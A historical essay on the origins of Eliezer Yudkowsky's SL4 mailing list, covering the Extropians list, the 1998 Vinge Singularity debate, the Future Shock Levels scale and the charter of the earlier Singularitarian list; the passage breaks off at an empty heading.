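# The SL4 mailing list: its founding, moderation and decline, 1999 to 2011

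## The Extropians list and online talk of the Singularity in the 1990s

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was an email discussion list about smarter-than-human intelligence, for readers who could already consider that prospect calmly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, started it at the age of twenty. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. SL4 branched off from the Extropians list, which was older and much busier, and where Yudkowsky had been arguing about the future for more than three years.

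Both lists had a long-running interest in the Singularity, the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future radically different and hard to predict. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge gave the idea the form that most later discussion started from. He named four ways it might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He reasoned that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will speed up and produce still greater minds. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

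A transhumanist favours using technology to carry human beings past their biological limits. "Singularitarian" is a narrower word. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined it in 1991 to mean a person who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, used it for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, five months after the SL4 list opened. Its declared purpose, according to Timelines, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be benevolent toward humans. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, offered the Extropians a first full account of how to build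 one. The account began as a small side paper to a longer work on AI design and grew to twice the length of the rest.

### How a mailing list worked

A mailing list was a discussion group run by email. A program on a host computer kept a file of subscribers' addresses and sent everyone in it a copy of each message written to the list's own address. From about 1995 the Extropians list ran on Majordomo, a free program that first appeared in 1992. Its author, Chapman, explained in *Majordomo* that people could subscribe and unsubscribe by themselves, while the list's owner either approved each request or just watched them go through. Cawley, in an article also titled *Majordomo*, pointed out that the owner could do the daily upkeep by email and did not need an account on the host machine.

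The software altered each message's headers so that replies went to the whole list by default, and anyone who wanted to answer a single person had to type in that person's address. McFadzean, the list's manager, and Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, explained this in a welcome message to new subscribers, which McFadzean (1996) reposted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. A chain of replies under one subject line made a thread. McFadzean and More encouraged prefixes such as "PHIL:", "SCI:" or "CHAT:", so that readers could tell what a message was about before opening it, and asked for "META:" on messages about the list itself.

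Many lists also had a web archive, in which another program turned the stored messages into pages that visitors could sort by author, date, subject or thread. The Extropians list got one in July 1996, and from then on a post could reach readers who had never subscribed.

The owner of a list controlled its membership and rules, but could less easily control what people wrote. The publisher O'Reilly notes that Majordomo managed a list's addresses but did not help moderate its messages. Nobody could recall an email once it was sent, and there were no votes or scores to hide weak posts. An owner could warn or remove the sender. Owners could not control private email between members, and Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, wrote that the Extropy Institute was not responsible for it.

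### The Extropians

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. More, a philosopher by training, had built a set of principles around it, including boundless expansion, self-transformation and "dynamic optimism". The Extropy Institute published a magazine, held conferences and sponsored the list. The Observer (1995) gave the movement a cover story that made fun of More's ponytail and a programme that ranged from space travel and immortality to "huge pectoral muscles".

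More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, recalled that the list began in 1991 or 1992. At first only members of the institute and other paying subscribers could join, and Burch wrote that most of them already knew one another. The list was also private. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, recalled that members had needed an author's permission to pass a message on to an outsider, and concluded that anything of value from those years was "essentially lost". The fee was dropped around 1995, when the list moved to Majordomo, and strangers began to join. Yudkowsky joined after this change. On hearing in June 1999 that nobody had archived the early years, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, largely in capital letters. More told him to relax, because More had kept practically all of the messages.

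The welcome message that McFadzean posted listed shared interests including life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival), the augmentation of human intelligence, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, space colonisation, and "individualist, voluntary" social institutions. Many subscribers called themselves libertarians. The reading list included Richard Dawkins on evolution, Eric Drexler on nanotechnology, Hans Moravec on robots and David Friedman on radical capitalism. Newcomers also learned that the list was not a place for "debating the basics". Anyone who defended socialised medicine, or dying a natural death at sixty, could expect to be refuted and then ignored. SL4 later applied the same principle with a higher threshold.

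In practice the discussion wandered a good deal. *Extropians By Subject*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists threads on quantum computers, stem cells and whether nanotechnology could arrive before AI, as well as on American gun law, the safety of tofu, the Concorde crash and Yudkowsky's name. Eugene Leitl had already complained in August 1996 that technical discussion was completely absent. More (1996), in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, answered that topics came and went, and that the list still had far fewer nasty fights than its rival, the Transhuman list.

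People still read the archive in large part because of who subscribed to the list. Subscribers over the years included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil, Julian Assange, and the cryptographers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. It counts some 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Giulio Prisco, who was there in the late 1990s, recalls in Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* that he loved the optimism but found the timelines unrealistic.

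The list's rules forbade fighting and insults. In 1996 the list had what McFadzean and More called a private legal code, with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator to hear appeals. Under the procedure that Burch announced in August 1998, a complainant had to identify the offending message and certify that they had first tried to settle the matter privately. The institute would either remove the offender or do nothing, and the losing side could appeal to a panel of ordinary institute members if enough volunteered. The institute offered all of this as a courtesy and kept the right to unsubscribe anyone at any time without notice.

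### How much mail

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wrote *The Extropian Creed*, a critical portrait of the movement, called the list "hugely active". The archive numbers its messages in sequence. Yudkowsky's announcement of 5 April 1999 is number 35623, and his Friendly AI announcement of 18 April 2001 is number 81520. That makes 45,897 messages in just over 24 months, or about 1,900 a month and a little more than sixty a day. Gaps or duplicates in the numbering would make this estimate somewhat inaccurate. As a partial check, the August 2000 index lists 1,633 messages, which is below the average but of the same order.

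Traffic had been lighter before that. *SITE: Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) was message 27336, sent on 7 September 1998, which implies about 1,200 messages a month between then and the following April. A weekly report from the spring of 1994, forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson, 1994), lists only 24 messages from 21 people, averaging about 2,500 bytes each. If that average held, a subscriber in 2000 was receiving some 150 kilobytes of text a day, including headers and quoted passages, and few people can have read all of it.

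### Yudkowsky before SL4

Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, was seventeen when he wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. Ten days later he sent a summary to a technologist whom *Fortune* had interviewed about nanotechnology. Other subscribers had talked of writing to the technologist, but none had. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the technologist that human history would end in less than thirty years.

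The argument assumed that computers double in power every eighteen months. If computers took over the research themselves, each doubling would take eighteen months of their own thinking time, but they would think twice as fast after each one. The first doubling would therefore take eighteen calendar months, the next nine, and the next four and a half. The infinite series adds up to three years, so computing power would become infinite three years after machines matched human researchers. Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, would take about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and adding the final three years put the Singularity in about 2025. In the same letter he called these arguments "totally implausible" because they were too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

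In 1998 he followed this with "Coding a Transhuman AI", an attempt to design one, and that September with "Singularity Analysis", which drew conclusions from that design. He wanted the Singularity to come quickly. He did not become seriously worried that great intelligence might come without benevolence until after he had co-founded the Singularity Institute. That worry led to Friendly AI.

### The Vinge discussion of September 1998

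"Singularity Analysis" was a contribution to an unusually well-organised debate. Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the Singularity were too broad to make progress, so he tried to confine this one to Vinge's version of the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, among them Minsky, Moravec, Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Thirteen did so, including Bostrom, More and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks from 6 September anyone on the Extropians list could join in.

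In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. In his opening post, *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998), he asked participants to keep to a few central issues, to make clear what claim they were debating before getting far into it, and to offer evidence "rather than just declaring our beliefs".

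Much of the argument was about whether faster or smarter minds would make progress explode. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, and raised two difficulties. Growth had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much change in growth. Finney replied that there might be a threshold, since computers still supplied a tiny share of the world's thinking power but would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years or so, which was perhaps not fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

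Hanson then turned to "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He objected that if the doubling time of computer hardware depended on how much thought went into it, the past should show this, and as far as he could tell, extra researchers had not shortened the doubling time in proportion. Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the supposed feedback loop was already running, and he saw no reason for growth to turn from exponential to explosive. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was only an illustration. He based his real case on positive feedback from improvements in intelligence itself, and on his belief that he personally could build a transhuman AI within five years, given a Manhattan Project and a brain's worth of computing power. Hanson's argument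 was stronger because he could point to history, even without exact figures, while much of Yudkowsky's reply was a statement of confidence.

Finney also questioned whether the future beyond the Singularity was as unknowable as people said. They usually compared humans to an insect trying to understand human beings. Finney argued that a butterfly is right, at a simple level, to treat a human as a large animal to avoid, and that humans might be able to make a few equally simple predictions about their successors.

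Bostrom had warned in his comment that "Singularity" covered at least three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came after. He could not tell which of them belonged to Vinge's definition. On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than any before. He said the rest was speculation, which he enjoyed. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden change arising from distributed computer systems, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never master complexity. Hanson (1998) gave up on the discussion in *Singularity: Vinge responds*. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to organise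 a discussion around, but found it was little more than an expectation of big changes once superhumans existed.

The experiment therefore failed by its organiser's own standard. It is still one of the best examples of the list's conversation. The exchange was pointed, well informed and mostly courteous, and the participants were ready to laugh at themselves. Near the end, Yudkowsky retold the debate in the style of the King James Bible, with each speaker, himself included, seeing the Singularity in the image of his own profession. Mitchell Porter joked that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin.

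Some subscribers were already looking for more specialized lists. During the same two weeks, one of them created a list on the nature of superintelligence on onelist.com, a site that hosted mailing lists. Another, in *Singularity mailing list*, recommended a list on the same site about preparing for the Singularity and surviving it. Yudkowsky also used onelist the following spring.

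## The 1999 essay on future shock levels

SL4 took its name from *Future Shock Levels*, a short essay that Yudkowsky published on the web in 1999. He sorted technologies into five levels, numbered zero to four, by how far they depart from ordinary life. A person's shock level (SL) was the highest level they could consider calmly. Hughes (2011), in *How shocked will you be by the future?*, wrote that Yudkowsky got the idea from talking with many kinds of futurists and noticing that some groups were shocked by things that did not shock others.

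The American writer Alvin Toffler had made the phrase "future shock" famous with his 1970 book of that title. According to EBSCO, a library publisher, Toffler argued that industrial society was giving way to a "superindustrial" one, in which rapid change in every area of life could ruin people. He described the symptoms as "shattering stress and disorientation" and blamed them for most social problems. The phrase may be older than the book, since Neil Postman, a critic of media and education, recalled that he and Charles Weingartner had used it in a 1963 talk.

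Slaughter (2001) wrote that future shock attracted wide attention in the early 1970s but "never became intellectually respectable", although it helped people express their worries about changing times. The Extropian Harvey Newstrom (2002), in *Re: greetings from Down Under*, told a new subscriber that technology had accelerated as predicted but that future shock "never really hit". These objections do little to weaken Yudkowsky's scale, because he had changed the term's meaning from Toffler's, which described a whole population worn down by changes already happening to it, to one person's reaction on hearing about a technology that does not exist yet.

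### The five levels

| Level | Technologies and ideas | People |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life, but not its frontiers | The average person, including most journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred, the new technology covered in *Wired* magazine | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering, new "alien" cultures | The average science fiction fan |
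| SL3 | Nanotechnology, AI equal to a human, slightly enhanced intelligence, uploading, complete redesign of the body, travel between galaxies | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, Jupiter Brains, Powers, complete redesign of the mind, Apotheosis, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

Yudkowsky also gave books as examples of SL1, the second-lowest level, including Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead* and Toffler's *Future Shock*, which gave the scale its name. At SL2, medical immortality means that doctors can prevent death from ageing and disease. People are still recognisably human, but they live longer and travel further.

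That changes at SL3. Nanotechnology here means machines that build things atom by atom, and uploading means copying the contents of a brain into a computer, so that the person goes on living as software. In his lecture notes (Rising 2008, *Society in Motion*), James Rising, who taught a course on the future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described transhumanists as focused on becoming the futuristic technology, and Singularity advocates as expecting the whole world to become it.

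Among the SL4 terms, a Jupiter Brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a giant planet. "Powers" comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which uses the word for minds so far beyond the human that people can barely deal with them. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) mentioned the possible belief that the Singularity would make every human a Power with a private network of universes. He used "Apotheosis" for the best outcome, endless growth in mind and personality for every human being. He accepted that this might be unattainable, and that superintelligences with no particular fondness for humanity might break people up into "spare atoms". A person at SL4 was therefore supposed to be able to consider both paradise and human extinction calmly.

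The Extropians had enough terms of this sort to fill a glossary. *Lexicon of Terms* credits Yudkowsky with coining a word in 1996, based on the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, for a person whose mental enhancement has a drawback. Newcomers had to learn the vocabulary as well as get used to the ideas.

The boundaries between the levels were loose. In October 2000 Yudkowsky gave galactic exploration as an example of SL2, although his essay had put travel between planets at SL2 and travel between galaxies at SL3. He left the top of the scale open, joking that if there was a Shock Level Five he was not sure he wanted to know about it. In 2010 a LessWrong contributor called Roko proposed one in a post titled *Shock Level 5: Big Worlds and Modal Realism*. A "big world" is a universe so large that it contains many copies of each of us, and modal realism is the philosophical view that every possible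 world is as real as our own. This would be a strange addition to the scale, because we either already live in a big world or do not, and nobody could choose whether to build one.

### Calm, fascination and belief

In a thread about how many transhumanists had children, Alex Bokov suggested that Extropians and followers of New Age spirituality might both score high on Yudkowsky's scale, but he thought that New Agers, unlike Extropians, did not balance their fanciful thinking with rational criticism. Yudkowsky replied on 14 October 2000 that Bokov had misunderstood the scale, which measured what a person could "take in stride", not how much the person knew. Someone at SL2 ought to be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Because New Agers "can still be impressed by pyramids", he put them at about SL −3.

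The joke depends on two ways of reading the scale. A person who talks all day about cosmic energies belongs near the top if the scale measures enthusiasm for extraordinary things. But if it measures what no longer shocks people, someone who marvels at a building more than four thousand years old has yet to get used to the ancient world, and must rank below SL0, which stands for the present day.

Yudkowsky then conceded that "just about everyone" was using the levels to describe what fascinated people. He wrote that he generally accepted "the sovereignty of the audience" in such matters and should probably revise the essay "one of these days". The popular usage lasted, and eight years later Rising's notes described the person at SL2 as a science fiction fan "obsessed" with futuristic technology.

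His answer dealt with New Agers but did not address Bokov's more general point. The scale gives the same score to people who are calm about an idea because they have thought it through and people who are calm because they have never examined it.

Other readers took the levels as a measure of belief. In *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, Peter de Blanc (2010) observed that people's shock levels mostly go up as they learn more. He thought this should not happen to a rational person, who would raise an estimate as soon as they expected future evidence to raise it. Their estimates should then move up and down unpredictably. De Blanc called the steady climb "an example of human insanity" and suggested that it happens because people picture the single most likely future instead of spreading their expectations over many.

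De Blanc imagined two futurists estimating the chances that molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion will arrive in the next hundred years. The ignorant one gives each a 20 per cent chance. The knowledgeable one gives molecular manufacturing 70 per cent, faster-than-light travel 8 per cent, and the other two 1 per cent each. Both sets add up to 0.8, so on average the two expect equally radical futures. But if each has to describe just one future, they will include only what they think more likely than not. The ignorant futurist then describes a world with no new technology and looks like an SL0, while the knowledgeable one describes a world with molecular manufacturing and looks like an SL3. De Blanc made an exception for SL4 because it concerns the consequences of one powerful technology rather than the sum of many.

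A commenter calculated the full odds. The ignorant futurist gives a 41 per cent chance that none of the four will arrive, against 27 per cent for the knowledgeable one, but gives about an 18 per cent chance that two or more will arrive, against 7 per cent. Someone who knows less can therefore think a very strange future more likely, which is hard to reconcile with a scale where knowledge and shock level rise together.

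Several commenters objected that de Blanc was criticising a different scale from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had defined shock levels by comfort, which can change predictably without any irrationality. One compared this to standing in front of a cliff every day for a month, when you can be fairly confident beforehand that you will be less afraid of heights by the end. Another, a former Singularitarian, was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without believing that it would happen.

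The second commenter also asked which people consider higher levels "more correct", as de Blanc had claimed. If Alice is at SL4 and Bob is at SL0, each thinks the other becomes more correct with every step towards their own level. People move in both directions, so the direction of a step cannot show who is right. De Blanc's remark may have been the example of the mind projection fallacy (mistaking a feature of one's own viewpoint for a fact about the world) that he said he had left in the post for readers to find.

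Other replies accepted that the scale measures belief, and argued that Alice can rationally predict how Bob's views will change as he learns what she already knows, as long as Bob does not know what is coming. Another commenter doubted that most people round small probabilities down to nothing, because most people never consider the possibilities at all. Together, the replies defend the 1999 essay convincingly. De Blanc's argument still applies to anyone who treats a high shock level as a sign of being right about the future, and his own account of the scale shows how easily an informed reader could do that.

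### Does the ranking flatter the people at the top?

In a short notice, *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, invited its readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". It suggested that they had probably picked correctly if lower levels seemed boring and higher ones looked "flaky". By this test, everyone finds their own level the sensible one. The institute said it was not endorsing any level as correct, but it called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread, and advised that careful wording could move people to higher levels.

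Yudkowsky ranked his own small group highest, and he enjoyed shocking people. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he hoped that Singularitarians would absorb some of the alienness of their subject, and added in brackets that they could then use it "to shock people at parties". Yudkowsky (2009) later argued in *Eutopia is Scary* that a truly good future would frighten us, just as our world would frighten people from the past. But he also warned that most possible changes are for the worse, and called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs.

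Treating calm as the goal is a problem because some future technologies may warrant fear. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and wanted a self-improving AI by 2010 largely so that it would arrive before nanotechnology did. A person frightened by nanotechnology would have understood something important about it, yet would rank below an Extropian who was not frightened. The definition does, however, allow sceptics to rank at the top. Hanson and Finney had debated the Singularity in 1998 with no sign of alarm while doubting much of what people claimed for it, so by Yudkowsky's own measure they had as good a claim to SL4 as he did. The ranking makes believers look better only when people use it to measure belief or enthusiasm, but as he had admitted, hardly anyone used it as he intended.

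### How far above someone's level to pitch an idea

Yudkowsky intended the scale mainly for people who had to explain the future to others. He held that it is hard to introduce anyone to an idea more than one level above their own. An idea one level up produces enthusiasm, two levels up a strong reaction of either wild enthusiasm or disbelief, and three levels up fear. He joked that an idea four levels up could get the speaker burned at the stake.

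His example was a conversation with someone who is still worried about virtual reality, at the low end of SL1. The speaker can safely go on to medical immortality, at the low end of SL2, because the listener already knows that doctors prolong life and has only to imagine them doing it much better. The speaker should not go on to nanotechnology or uploading, at SL3, because the listener might well believe it. Someone uneasy about spending an hour in a simulated room would then have to think about living in a computer for good. The example does not quite fit the definition, since a person who still worries about virtual reality has not reached SL1 and is therefore two levels below medical immortality.

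He soon turned the rule into advice on publicity. In *Memetics*, Yudkowsky (2000) offered the Extropians ten suggestions in the style of the Ten Commandments. The third was to convey enough future shock for an audience to feel, but not so much that the audience "runs screaming into the night". Another was to talk first about knowledge and ending the suffering of the poor, and to leave immortality and wealth until later, because audiences had learned to disapprove of wanting those.

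Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and science writer, objected to the first suggestion, to avoid "ostentatious incredulity". He used mock disbelief deliberately, to side with conventional readers before asking them to think again. After decades of writing for the public, he was sure that most readers would "smirk and flip the page" if told plainly what Extropians took for granted. Yudkowsky asked whether Broderick had ever seen anyone do this, whether it took one level of future shock or two, and how many people nanotechnology could still shock now that *Time* magazine had featured it. He admitted that he did not know the answers to the equivalent questions about his own approach. The essay's series of reactions was thus a guess from experience, and an idea's level could fall as the press made it familiar.

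The rule also affects discussion among people who already know the ideas, because a writer addressing readers at every level must either start from the basics each time or alarm some of them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky dealt with this by separating the material. He was willing to tone down introductory pages but saw no point in toning down advanced websites, even if hostile readers might find them.

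A discussion list cannot separate its readers so easily, because everyone receives the same messages. The essay ranked the Extropians at SL3, one level below the Singularitarians, so talk of the Singularity should have made them enthusiastic rather than afraid. But enthusiasm was also a distraction for anyone who wanted to take the Singularity as given and move on to the next question. When Yudkowsky announced his first Singularitarian list in April 1999, he praised the Extropians at their best as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He planned to send anyone who needed an introduction to such technologies back to the Extropians rather than provide it on his own list. SL4 kept this division of labour, and its charter took the top of the scale as its starting point. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited the Extropians to the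 list's first live chat and explained that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

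## The first Singularitarian list and the founding of SL4, 1999 to 2000

Before SL4, Yudkowsky tried a stricter kind of list. On 5 April 1999 he told the Extropians about a new list on onelist.com, for Singularitarians only. He called it "sing" rather than "singularitarian" because onelist put a list's name in the subject line of every message. He asked people to subscribe at once, so that he could vet them, but not to post until 11 April. The charter he sent with the announcement gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999". He must have meant April, since 11 April was a Sunday, 11 March was a Thursday, and he had published the charter only on 4 April. The error stayed on the list's web page, and Timelines repeats it.

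### Who could join

In the charter, Yudkowsky named the Extropians list as the closest thing the new list had to a parent. He reported that people kept complaining that too little of its discussion was practical, that no one in the discussion had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor. He wanted to attract "Internet tycoons", science fiction authors and AI researchers, and thought the list should be worth their while even if they were only slightly interested in the Singularity. Anyone who had not yet contributed to the Singularity and had nothing that others badly needed would have to meet the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and relevance.

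He admitted this was unfair. A member needed "time, brains, influence, or money", and how much dedication he also asked for would depend on supply and demand. Singularitarians seemed to have plenty of brains but not much money, so he expected to let in "any random millionaire" who was interested. He hoped the enthusiasts would learn some pragmatism from the millionaires and teach them some dedication.

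Applicants registered with onelist and then wrote to Yudkowsky. Unless he already knew them, they had to send the first message they planned to post, a link showing why he "should be begging" them to join, or a short account of themselves. The account covered how long they had known about the Singularity, which projects interested them and what they could contribute, along with a writing sample and the name of a Singularitarian or Extropian who could vouch for them. Yudkowsky thought the first moments would decide whether the list succeeded. In his "nightmare scenario", "enthusiastic idiots" would post misspelt, impractical proposals and argue with everything on ideological grounds until the real Singularitarians left.

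Yudkowsky (1999) answered questions about the announcement on 9 April in *Singularitarians policy*. He wrote that the list was for volunteers, students, writers and researchers as well as rich people, but that it had to be good enough that "even people whose time is valuable" could read it. Asked whether it was anglocentric to remove members who could not spell, he excused non-native speakers as long as they could spell in some language. He argued that one writer's effort saves effort for many readers, but his main reason for the rule was that spelling was an easy test of whether an applicant had a clue.

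He also had no objection to members who never posted, provided they were trying to bring the Singularity about, but people who were merely curious had to stay out. A curious person might help a little more after reading the whole list than after reading a weekly summary, but he thought this gain was smaller than the loss from members being less willing to share business ideas in front of onlookers. The summary was still only an idea, and he planned to ask the members whether he could post one to the Extropians, perhaps leaving out names and anything proprietary.

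The charter therefore asked members to treat every post as "semi-confidential" unless its author had marked it public, so that they could mention their incomes or discuss bright ideas without giving them away. Yudkowsky recommended encryption for real secrets. Outsiders who knew something useful could ask a member to forward it, which he called one of the best ways to show that they belonged.

### What members could write about

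Most posts were supposed to be announcements. Members could ask and answer questions, but only a project or a business proposal justified a long discussion, and nobody had to reply to anything. Yudkowsky did not mind low traffic as long as the posts were good. His golden rule for doubtful cases was that a post "can be boring, or trivial, but never both". He promised to start by posting data on how ordinary internet users reacted to the Singularity, an assessment of the commercial potential of AI, and some business ideas.

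He also drew up tags for subject lines. Most of them named a kind of work or message, whereas the Extropians' tags mostly named fields, such as science or philosophy.

| Tag | Use |
|---|---|
| MEME | Popularising the Singularity, including evidence of how people react to it |
| BUSI | Starting and staffing companies, and business ideas for others to take up |
| RES | Offers of ordinary resources and requests for them, such as web space or a brain scan |
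| PROJ | Projects that are not companies |
| TECH/BUSI | Technology as it bears on a business |
| ARTICLE | An opinion that the author thinks members should hear |
| VOTE | Polls of the members |
| TRIBE | Events that bind members together, such as meetings at conventions |
| JOIN | A new member's introduction |
| RATN | Objections to an error of reasoning in an earlier post |
| META | The list itself |

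Tags were optional, but because members might be filtering their mail by tag, a tagged message had to keep to the tag's subject, except under RATN and META. Yudkowsky pointed out that there was no tag for technology alone.

Opinion was allowed mainly in ARTICLE posts, and he limited how far an argument over an article could run. Someone could post a response and the author could answer it, as in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, but the exchange had to stop there. A critic who wanted to continue could move to the Extropians list, or wait at least a week and post a counter-article "of equal quality and originality". Anyone who needed to know who had won could call a vote. Hanson's exchange with Finney the previous September would just have fitted this rule, but the Vinge discussion as a whole would not have.

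Members could also vote to establish what Singularitarians as a group believed. Yudkowsky wanted at least 80 per cent support before anyone spoke in their name, and wanted every poll to include an option saying that the subject was unsuitable for a Singularitarian consensus.

The RATN tag was for quarrels. Yudkowsky accepted that he could not effectively ban attacks on other people's posts, so he tried to make them useful. He suggested that critics begin by naming the fallacy, if it had a name, and he encouraged bystanders to say who was right, so that the winner could stop arguing without seeming to concede. If the exchange became boring, he would tell both sides to continue in private.

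The charter excluded four kinds of discussion: whether a future is desirable in principle, techniques of personal improvement, philosophy and ethics, and any question that did not involve an immediate choice on the way to a reachable goal. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for action, or recommend one as worth popularising. Otherwise these subjects belonged on the Extropians list, along with debate about the future in general. Members could, however, argue normally about any Singularity topic too sensitive to discuss in public.

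The ban on ethics looks odd in hindsight, because much of Yudkowsky's later work concerned what a superintelligence would value. In the 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he recalled a time when he "was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". Anyone who believed that had little reason to settle moral questions before a superintelligence existed.

In the charter he promised to "actually enforce the topic rules", but he also wrote that he would not enforce topic discipline strictly. He seems to have had different people in mind. New members had to show that they could keep to the topic list, but for those who had proved themselves it was "only a suggestion". He claimed no authority over other Singularitarians, and described his control of the membership as merely "the job of guessing" who was one. But he could refuse applicants, and although nobody checked messages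 before they went out, he warned that he would summarily remove anyone who strayed off topic, reasoned badly or published private posts.

### What became of the first list

According to Timelines, members of the Singularitarian list first heard about *The Plan to Singularity*, then titled "Creating the Singularity", on 17 September 1999. The first full version went out on 1 January 2000 to the Singularitarian, Extropians and Transhuman lists.

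In that document, Yudkowsky gave the list a role in recruitment. He wanted likely helpers to learn first about the Singularity, then about the effort to bring it about, and then where to find the mailing list. He did not want introductory pages to mention that a Singularitarian group existed.

The *Plan* also suggests that the list had attracted few tycoons so far. Yudkowsky knew of at least three people who might volunteer part-time. He thought that starting work properly would take about $100,000, with $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years, and he warned that without funding he would soon have to go part-time himself. He proposed a non-profit Singularity Institute to employ developers and collect donations, but was "extremely reluctant" to found it because he did not think he had the personality for it. The most likely board members lived all over the world, so he expected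 them to meet online. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, first published the same day, Yudkowsky conceded that Singularitarian activism might for now "consist simply of waiting for something to do", which would have left a list limited to practical business with little to discuss.

It is unclear when the list closed, but it seems to have continued after SL4 was founded. Its page later appeared on the Singularity Institute's website with a note, quoted by Timelines, that Yudkowsky controlled the list as an individual. The April 2001 revision of the *Plan* still invited readers to join the list.

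### SL4's first months

SL4's archive dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000, a little under ten months after the Singularitarian list opened. A history page on LessWrong's wiki says Yudkowsky created SL4 and its chat channel "around 2001". That date is too late for the list, because messages survive from the spring of 2000.

One day before that first message, Assange (2000) asked the Extropians whether their list had a moderated or filtered version, without the "area 51 debutantes" and the "diy guides to sex organ modification". The timing was probably a coincidence, but the request shows that the old complaint about poor posts was still current, and that Yudkowsky was not the only subscriber who wanted a more selective list.

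SL4 also started on onelist. On 12 March a subscriber called Patrick sent the list that day's *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology would let a single malicious person release something that copied itself and could not be recalled. He said the result might be "something like extinction" within two generations. He thought this threat was worse than nuclear weapons because those are hard to build. When the reporter asked how he would stop it, Joy had no clear answer.

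Three weeks later, in *washington post article*, Greg A (2000), the chief executive of Fact Technologies, proposed using the kind of technology the company was developing to extend human control over the universe, while restraining the technology's growth enough to preserve "our essential humanity". The working example was a telephone assistant about as competent as a high-school intern, well below Shock Level Four. The sales pitch would have fit the Singularitarian list's charter, but an open-ended discussion of human extinction and what kind of future to want would have been out of place there.

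Other early posts simply shared news. In June, turbocrazed (2000) passed on an Associated Press report in *New Chip Mimics Human Brain*. The report described a fingernail-sized circuit that imitated some of the brain's wiring but could not learn.

Many of the people involved also read the Extropians list. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) welcomed Samantha Atkins to that list in September and mentioned that she had already read Samantha's messages on SL4. Sabine had subscribed to the Extropians list since the end of 1998, mostly without posting, and had met her husband, Brian, there. She moved to the United States in July 2000. On the 27th of that month, the Singularity Institute's three founders, Sabine, Brian and Yudkowsky, incorporated it in Georgia.

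The institute's founding made much of the *Plan* out of date. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of it obsolete and added the note "It's been initiated" under the heading on how to start an institute.

### How SL4's rules differed

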